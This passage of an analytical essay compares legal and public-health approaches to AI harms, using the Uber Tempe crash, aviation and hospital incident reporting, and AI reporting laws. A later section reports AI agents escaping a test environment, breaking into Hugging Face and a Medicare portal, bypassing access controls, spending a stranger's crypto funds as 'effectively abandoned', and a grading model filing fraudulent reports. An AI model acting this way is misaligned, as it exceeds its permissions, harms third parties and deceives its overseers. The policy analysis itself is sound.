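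A similar fund for chatbot injuries would need its own table of injuries. Bleeding after wrong advice about warfarin might qualify, because doctors know how warfarin interacts with other drugs and the chat log would record the advice. Nobody could yet write the entry for suicide or psychosis, since the estimates of distress among users don't show how much of it chatbots cause.

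## Who is blamed under each classification?

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A criminal court eventually punished the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Federal investigators, who cannot punish anyone, traced the crash to decisions throughout the company and in state government.

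### The last 5.6 seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, and Vasquez's job was to take over if something went wrong. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a cyclist. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

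The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard afterwards if braking could only soften the crash. Vasquez was supposed to brake when the software didn't. She had been looking down for about five seconds, and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

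### The driver and the company

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further. Perhaps she faced the usual difficulty in prosecuting a company, which is that many people each make part of a decision and none of them is clearly reckless.

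Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County. She recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night". From then on, the criminal case was about Vasquez. The NTSB had published preliminary findings in 2018 but did not adopt its final report until eight months after Polk's decision.

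Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was bound to happen. Phone records show that her personal phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said that it was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided what she had been doing.

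The civil dispute ended sooner. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, says Uber quickly settled with the family. The company therefore paid without a court ruling on whether the car was defective.

Under its rules, the National Transportation Safety Board does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits over the same accident. In its Uber investigation, the board looked for every safeguard that could have prevented the death and found several that Uber had removed or never had.

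| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber had switched it off because its radar might interfere with Uber's | Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on |
| Uber's emergency braking | Waited one second, and did not brake hard just to soften a crash | Uber phased out the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |
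| Pedestrian detection | Did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Allows for them, and keeps a record of their path |
| Second employee in the car | Uber had stopped using one about five months earlier | Uber brought the second employee back |
| Checks on safety drivers | Cameras filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the video | A system alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away |

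Even so, the NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. So an investigation that does not assign blame can still list the driver's conduct first and include the victim's. News reports repeated the ranking. Newsday, for example, reported that the board considered Vasquez's failure to watch the road the main cause, and listed Uber's failings among the contributing factors.

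### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be blamed despite having had little control over what happened. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

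One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

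Her other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it hands over control in the specified way. So if the handover itself is the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

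Advocates of self-driving cars often say that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an opinion piece by a former safety adviser to the US road-safety agency, disputes this. It says the agency described the driver's error only as the last event in the chain leading to the crash, and warned against reading it as the cause.

Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, and nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the public reports. By then, investigators had identified the manufacturer as responsible. She suggests that an operator is most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, when people can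 see a human mistake but not the design faults.

The theory is persuasive, but it rests on a few accidents Elish chose and the headlines about them, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Vasquez's case also fits it only partly. The Three Mile Island operators lacked information they needed, whereas Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking at the road, and she broke a rule against using her phone. But people are very bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without a crash, according to a statement by the NTSB's vice chairman. It seems fair to blame both Vasquez for looking away and Uber for relying on one person to keep watching.

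### Does the machine get a discount?

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame between a driver and a car. Its data are from 2017, before the Tempe crash. In the first of its three studies, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was meant to correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, much as in Tempe. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale. The table gives the averages across both questions.

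| Main driver and second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed machines less when a human shared the mistake than when another machine did. They had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference. When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the other would have missed, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human.

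These figures support only half of Elish's metaphor. People do blame the machine less, but they don't seem to blame the human more as a result. A human who shared the mistake with a machine scored 78 or 73, about the same as the 74 for one who shared it with another human, so the total blame was lower when a machine was involved. If the same thing happens in public debate, the main danger is that people are too easy on companies like Uber, rather than too hard on drivers like Vasquez.

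A second study, with 779 participants, also found the discount. The machine's rating fell from 76 in a fully self-driving car to 60 or 49 in cars that shared control with a human. Participants gave the person in the fully self-driving car a rating of 33, although that person had no control over it. In a third study, 973 participants read about a car that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and it made no difference whether a human or a machine was driving. The discount may therefore apply only to clear mistakes.

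Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may assign carmakers too little blame, and that government safety rules may work better than lawsuits. But unlike the experiment's participants, jurors spend days hearing evidence about a car's design. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for his dropped phone, ran through a junction and killed a young woman. Consistent with the experiment, the jury blamed the driver more, assigning him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent, but it still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

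### How the story is told

News coverage can influence blame even when nobody chooses a legal category. In experiments in the 1980s, described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news programmes that differed in one report. Some viewers saw a report about a particular case, such as one poor family, and others saw one about general conditions, such as national poverty figures. Those who saw the particular case were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their poverty, while those who saw the general report more often held society or the government responsible.

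The effect varied by subject. Viewers mostly held society responsible for unemployment whichever report they saw, perhaps because they already had firm views. Still, the results suggest a problem for the public-health approach to AI, because AI failures usually reach the public as stories about one person. The effect may also be different for chatbots than for poverty, because a news report about a dead teenager usually includes a company that the parents are suing, which gives viewers someone to blame besides the teenager.

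In a 2011 study, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus", with only that word changed in some versions. About three-quarters of the people who read about a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. Hardly any of them thought the metaphor had influenced their answer.

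In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that added a version of the text without a metaphor and also asked people for their views before they read it. They found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime policy had changed since their first study, which made the original answer choices a poor measure. They found the effect again with revised choices. The effect is probably small, since it depends so much on the wording of the answers.

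In a 2020 experiment on credit and blame, Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people about a portrait that artists had made with AI and sold at auction. Participants gave the human artist more responsibility when the text described the AI as a tool than when it described the AI as an agent. If this carries over to harm, Attorney General Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person could work against him by leading people to blame the chatbot instead of OpenAI's managers, even though it makes the conduct sound worse.

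Calling AI a product avoids that problem, because a product has a maker. But LawAI's *AI is Like…*, the review of AI metaphors, warns that the label suggests AI will fit easily into product-safety rules. Those rules may miss risks that arise during development. They may also miss damage to people's rights that is hard to describe as harm to a consumer. For instance, a company may attract little blame for training a dangerous model if nobody has sold the model yet.

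### Who answers when AI fails

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined how people and companies reacted to 962 failures in the AI Incident Database. The public record identified both the developer and the deployer in 71.5 percent of them. One might expect the most accountability in those cases, since there is somebody to hold responsible.

The database's editors tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as "responses". They meant the tag for public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledged the incident, but only five of the reports fitted that description. None of the five gave enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

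In many other reports, the company answered a journalist's question by blaming someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, blamed the outside firm that had supplied the articles. The developer of a system that predicts sepsis said hospitals could adjust it to suit their practice. OpenAI used a more serious version of the same defence when it argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT.

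Cases where one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Cases where neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with a tagged response. Most of these involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues suggest that having nobody to hold responsible may have increased public demand for action.

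After fake nude images of students reportedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised, the police investigated, and state and federal politicians proposed new laws. The debate was almost entirely about punishing whoever makes or shares such images, and little of it concerned the social media companies that let people post them anonymously.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the responses to deepfakes came from parents, police and legislators, so they measure outrage rather than whether anyone accepted responsibility. The response percentages also cover only 48 incidents. The database relies on English-language news and a few very active editors, so it can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is.

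A company's response may also depend on who is harmed. Microsoft responded with a blog post after Tay harmed ordinary users. In 2023, its news service placed an AI-generated poll about a woman's death beside a *Guardian* article. The newspaper complained, and Microsoft began an investigation. Richards and colleagues infer that organisations get better responses than individuals, but the two incidents were seven years apart, and Microsoft may have become more careful in that time.

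Reporters often blame the driver for a Tesla crash, but when cars on Autopilot hit parked police cars and fire engines, some asked why Tesla was allowed to sell the system. Several similar crashes in a row are hard to explain as one person's mistake, so counting cases, as a health agency would, can move blame from drivers to the manufacturer.

### Is blame useful?

Supporters of blame say that companies don't answer for their failures unless someone makes them. The incident records give this some support. Among incidents with responses, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company had harmed users of a system it had both built and deployed. In three, the authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly offered a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial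 recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

The Tempe crash supports the same view less directly. The NTSB could only recommend changes. In its final report, 20 months after the crash, it criticised Arizona for still not requiring companies to submit a safety plan before testing cars on public roads. Uber did make the changes in the table, many of them before it resumed testing in December 2018. But Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the company. Those pressures, bad publicity and sincere regret could all have contributed, and nobody can now tell how much each did.

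Critics reply that people stop investigating once they have found someone to blame, which is roughly what happened in the criminal case. After Polk cleared Uber, the remaining questions were what Vasquez could have seen and which phone she was looking at, and her plea ended the inquiry into those too. The court's sentence does not mention that Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.

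But the prosecution did not stop the NTSB's investigation, which had already begun. Blame did not stop investigators in Elish's historical examples either. Much of the evidence that the Three Mile Island control room was badly designed comes from official inquiries conducted while newspapers were blaming the operators. Blame narrowed what the public heard and, in Tempe, who was punished, but experts still found the other causes. Blame may do more damage by discouraging people from reporting failures.

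Removing blame also has drawbacks. People who hear a biological explanation of addiction blame the patient less but are more pessimistic about recovery. Describing an AI-related death as the result of a dozen contributing factors can make it seem that nobody in particular should have acted differently. The NTSB partly avoided this by tying each failure to someone who could correct it and addressing recommendations by name to Uber, Arizona and the federal road-safety agency.

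It could do so because it had access to the car's data and to Uber's employees. Its mandate covers transport, so it doesn't investigate deaths that follow conversations with a chatbot. Most of what the public knows about the safeguards in Adam Raine's case comes from his parents' lawsuit, whose purpose is to establish that OpenAI was to blame.

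## Does the classification change whether failures are reported?

A report of a failure can help other people avoid repeating it, but prosecutors and plaintiffs can use it as evidence against whoever wrote it. A health agency cares more about continuing to receive reports than about punishing anyone for what they reveal. Aviation and medicine have dealt with this conflict for decades, and their records give some idea of how much fear of punishment reduces reporting. Governments have only recently begun to write reporting rules for AI.

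### Confidential reports from American pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots, controllers and others to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Pilots had reason to be wary, because the FAA can also fine them and suspend their licences. Within months the FAA handed the job of collecting the reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

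According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA deletes anything in a report that could identify the people involved. It cuts the strip with the reporter's name off the form and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports and is not allowed to use them to penalise anyone.

People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from a radar recording, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or violations that show that a pilot is incompetent. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

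NASA's *ASRS*, a short account of the system, counts more than 558,000 reports by about 2002, but that total alone doesn't show that confidentiality persuaded people to report. Air traffic controllers, for example, could already report to NASA in confidence, but Rosenkrans (2012) found that they filed far more reports once the FAA gave them their own safety programme. Better evidence comes from countries that changed the legal protection itself.

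### Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. In 2001, the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system.

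According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a pilot, controller or mechanic who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence, alcohol or drugs. Their employer can still retrain them or take them off duty for safety reasons. Failing to report an incident or leaking a report is punishable by a fine.

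Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which the regulator presented to an international conference, describes the system's early results. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent, and the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Almost a quarter concerned air traffic control, including a type of event that people had not reported before.

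The law introduced a duty to report, a promise of secrecy, and immunity at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The earlier drop is more informative because it followed a change in secrecy alone. However, Denmark's accident investigators also stopped sharing extra information with the regulator after 1997, which may have contributed to the drop.

In 2000, Dutch prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers over a 1998 near miss on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal later reported that incident reports from Dutch controllers had halved after the prosecution, although a European official said reports had not fallen similarly across the continent. Dekker and Laursen, two writers on aviation safety, say more generally that reports increase greatly when a reporting system becomes confidential and can dry up when courts threaten to expose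 the people who file them.

These are simple before-and-after comparisons, mostly from people who wanted more protection for reporters. But fear probably played some part, since reporting fell in both countries when exposure became more likely and rose again in Denmark when the law removed the threat.

### Hospitals and the Vaught case

American medicine protects reports in a similar way. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send reports of errors to a patient-safety organisation, and courts generally can't use those reports as evidence. The ordinary medical record stays available, so an injured patient can still sue. A judge can release a protected report for a criminal trial only if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

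The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, shows the limits of such protection. In December 2017 she meant to give a 75-year-old patient a sedative before a scan, but she overrode a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet and took out a drug that paralyses the muscles instead. The patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family, but did not report the error to regulators as it should have.

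An anonymous tip brought federal inspectors to the hospital in 2018, and prosecutors charged Vaught the next year. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Her admission to colleagues did not start the case, but jurors heard a recording of what she later told state investigators.

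Nursing organisations warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from admitting mistakes. The fear is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published counts of error reports before and after the verdict like those from Denmark. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law protecting health workers from prosecution for most unintentional errors, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If other states don't pass similar laws, researchers could compare error reporting in Kentucky and its neighbours.

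Hospital staff also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers look for injuries from medical care in patients' records and check whether the hospitals' own reporting systems contained them. Only about 14 percent were there. In most of the missing cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event, so immunity would not have helped.

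### When more reports mean fewer incidents

Suppose a type of AI system causes 100 incidents in a year and its developers report 20 percent of them. The government then gives legal protection to those who report incidents and uses the reports to correct the worst faults. The next year the systems cause 70 incidents and developers report 60 percent of them.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
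| Actual incidents | 100 | 70 | Down 30% |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% | Three times as high |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 42 | Up 110% |

A journalist who saw only the last row would conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous. It would be worse to conclude that AI had become safer when it had become more dangerous. If a prosecution frightened developers into reporting 10 percent of incidents instead of 20, while actual incidents rose from 100 to 120, the recorded number would fall from 20 to 12, and the prosecutor might take credit for the drop. The count of recorded suicides in Ireland had the same weakness.

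Something like the first case happened in Danish aviation. In autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. In Christensen's figures for private pilots, incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to 9 in 2006. The campaign probably made pilots notice and report incursions before it made them less common. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the period, close to the 2002 total, so pilots don't seem to have stopped reporting.

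A regulator can reduce this confusion by measuring the share of incidents that people report, as the American inspector general did with patients' records. For a chatbot, outsiders would read a random sample of conversations and check how many of the dangerous ones the developer had recorded. The regulator would also need to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, to allow for growth.

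### What AI developers have to report

Companies say little in public about AI failures unless they are required to. Since the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging responses in 2023, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one, according to Richards and colleagues.

Several laws now require reporting. The table compares four of them with an older order on automated-vehicle crashes from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

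| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of "high-risk" systems, and in some cases deployers | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models | Makers and operators of self-driving cars and some driver-assistance systems |
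| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Little effect expected before December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2021, with major changes in June 2025 |
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone | The same definition as California's | A crash that causes, for example, a death or a trip to hospital; for self-driving cars, many minor crashes too |
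| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Five days, or monthly for minor crashes |
| Publicity | None required | None required | None for single reports; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | None required for single reports | NHTSA publishes the data with some details removed |
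| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Each member state decides | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million |
| Protection from use in court | Officials must keep secrets, but no immunity | Officials must keep secrets, but no immunity | Exempt from public-records requests, but no immunity | No immunity | No immunity |

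Article 73 takes effect later than the date originally set in the Act. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems, and the duty to report incidents makes little sense until a system counts as high-risk.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that whether a failure must be reported depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. California's law covers one kind of event even if no harm has occurred yet, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An earlier version of New York's law tied reporting to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or cost $1 billion, but legislators replaced that with California's definition.

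The EU rules cover ordinary chatbot injuries much more broadly than California's do. If a general-purpose model with systemic risk told a man on warfarin to take ibuprofen and he had a severe stomach bleed, the EU rules would arguably require its developer to report serious harm to his health within 15 days. California would probably not require a report, because the developer had not lost control of the model and an injury to one person is not a catastrophe. The same is true of most of the suicides in the San Francisco lawsuits.

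A European report also might not reach others who could learn from it. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

The crash order comes closest to a public-health register because it covers many minor events and makes the data public. Companies can also be penalized for withholding or misreporting information about crashes. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which ran her over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

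That case shows that criminal law can support reporting. Cruise's offence was misleading the regulator, not failing to avoid the pedestrian, so the case gave other companies a reason to file complete reports. The Dutch prosecution of controllers over the near miss itself discouraged their colleagues from reporting. But the threat of penalties doesn't guarantee that reports arrive on time. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

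### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has published much more than these laws require about its agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by browsing the internet and running code. It began doing so under pressure. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the company reported on July 21, 2026 that one of its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

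OpenAI did not disclose everything at that point. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had filled a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers with roughly 17,000 posts (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", and cites a Reuters report that it kept quiet while facing criticism over Hugging Face. If Reuters is right, fear of exposure discourages AI companies from reporting failures, much as it discouraged Danish pilots.

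OpenAI then promised a disclosure policy and published six cases on September 16. The policy covers unauthorised actions, attempts to avoid oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that the total had reached 19 by mid-October. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task. Its written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

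Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The cluster might mean its models behaved worse then, or that its reviewers searched those months more carefully.

Future totals, like the invented figures above, will be hard to interpret because they depend on both how many incidents occur and what share is found. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which should reduce the number of incidents. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all of that activity, which should increase the share it finds. It could therefore publish 40 cases next year even if its agents had become safer.

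Few of the published cases would clearly have required a report under the laws in the table, since nobody died or was injured. The closest may be one from October 6, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings. California would require a report if that deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is debatable. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the wiki posts don't fit any of the categories in Europe's code of practice either.

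### The Medicare breach

One incident led a government to propose new reporting rules. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament.

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public.

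Nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute only learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and called it "unacceptable". He criticised both the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. Investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

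OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell Australia, and it knew about the breach for the last 29 of them. A 15-day deadline starting on August 12 would have expired on August 27, and a 72-hour deadline on August 15. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when the company apparently hadn't noticed what its agent had done.

Most reporting laws count the deadline from when a company discovers an incident, which gives a careless company more time than a watchful one. The FAA's rule is stricter, because a pilot's ten days to report can start when the pilot *should have been* aware of the violation. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to monitor their agents, although courts would have to decide how quickly a company should find one bad run among billions. Automated monitoring would not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in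 which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

### What each classification would have required

If the breach was a crime, OpenAI had no general duty to report itself. Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police, but computer crimes usually require intent, and no employee seems to have wanted the agent to break in. A company that fears prosecution may also want its lawyers to examine an incident before it tells the victim. Legislators can address this by making it a separate offence not to report an incident, much as they make it an offence for a driver to hit someone and leave.

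Product law requires American companies that make ordinary consumer goods to tell a federal agency within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But that requirement does not clearly apply to chatbots, and it would fit this case badly because OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone. A manufacturer's duty to warn after a sale would not have covered Services Australia either, since it was not a customer. There was also little to sue over because no one was injured, and a lawsuit can't uncover an incident that the victim doesn't know about.

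If the breach had been classified as a public-health hazard, it would have been reportable whether or not anyone was hurt or at fault. Australia had no such rule for AI. Its data-breach scheme, outlined in OAIC's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024), requires organisations to notify the people affected when personal information is involved, but this agent apparently took no personal information.

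In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This requirement would cover near misses and the German wiki. The review also called for options for a new crime of "failure to prevent" harmful conduct. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

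The two recommendations could undermine each other. A developer that reported a breach on time would give prosecutors evidence that it had failed to prevent it. Australia has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, but a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. Legislators could write a similar defence for AI and count prompt reporting towards it, so that the offence would apply mainly to companies that did not report breaches.

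### Would aviation's protections suit AI companies?

OpenAI's disclosures have already been used against it. Florida's lawyers cited the Medicare breach in their request to halt new models, 18 days after OpenAI had emailed Services Australia. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that the company preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI still published cases in October, so legal exposure did not stop its disclosures entirely. But it was under intense public scrutiny by then, and other developers could conclude that disclosing failures invites legal action.

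Copying Denmark's immunity would still be a mistake. It protects individual pilots and controllers, who gain nothing from a near miss, and the pilots are often on the same aircraft as the people they endanger. A developer, however, may have saved money by not testing an agent properly. If a report gave the whole company immunity, the company could take the risk, report the damage within 72 hours and leave the victims to pay for it.

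A narrower protection would cover the report but not the facts in it. Prosecutors and plaintiffs couldn't use the report, but they could still demand the chat logs and test results and question employees. Similarly, an American patient can still use the ordinary medical record. Engineers who report problems inside a company also need protection, and California's law already forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

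Confidentiality would be harder to copy for AI. Denmark has thousands of licence holders, so the regulator can publish what happened without revealing who was involved. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If a summary had said that "one developer's agent" had broken into an Australian Medicare portal, people would soon have identified the developer.

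## Which classification gives developers the strongest reason to prevent harm?

A developer decides how much to spend on preventing failures long before a court or regulator gets involved. In the usual economic model, a company buys a safeguard if it expects to save more than it spends. Companies also care about their reputations, and many of their employees would hate to hurt anyone, so the model can't predict what a particular developer will do. But it can show where the law gives a company too little reason to act.

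Suppose a developer's AI system has a 5 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a safeguard that costs $2 million a year would cut that chance to 2 percent. Expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size of the harm) would fall from $5 million to $2 million a year. Spending $2 million to prevent $3 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society, so the developer ought to buy the safeguard.

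### Reasonable care and a sunken barge

The American judge Learned Hand put similar arithmetic into the law of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide who should pay for a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk in a crowded wartime harbour, so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

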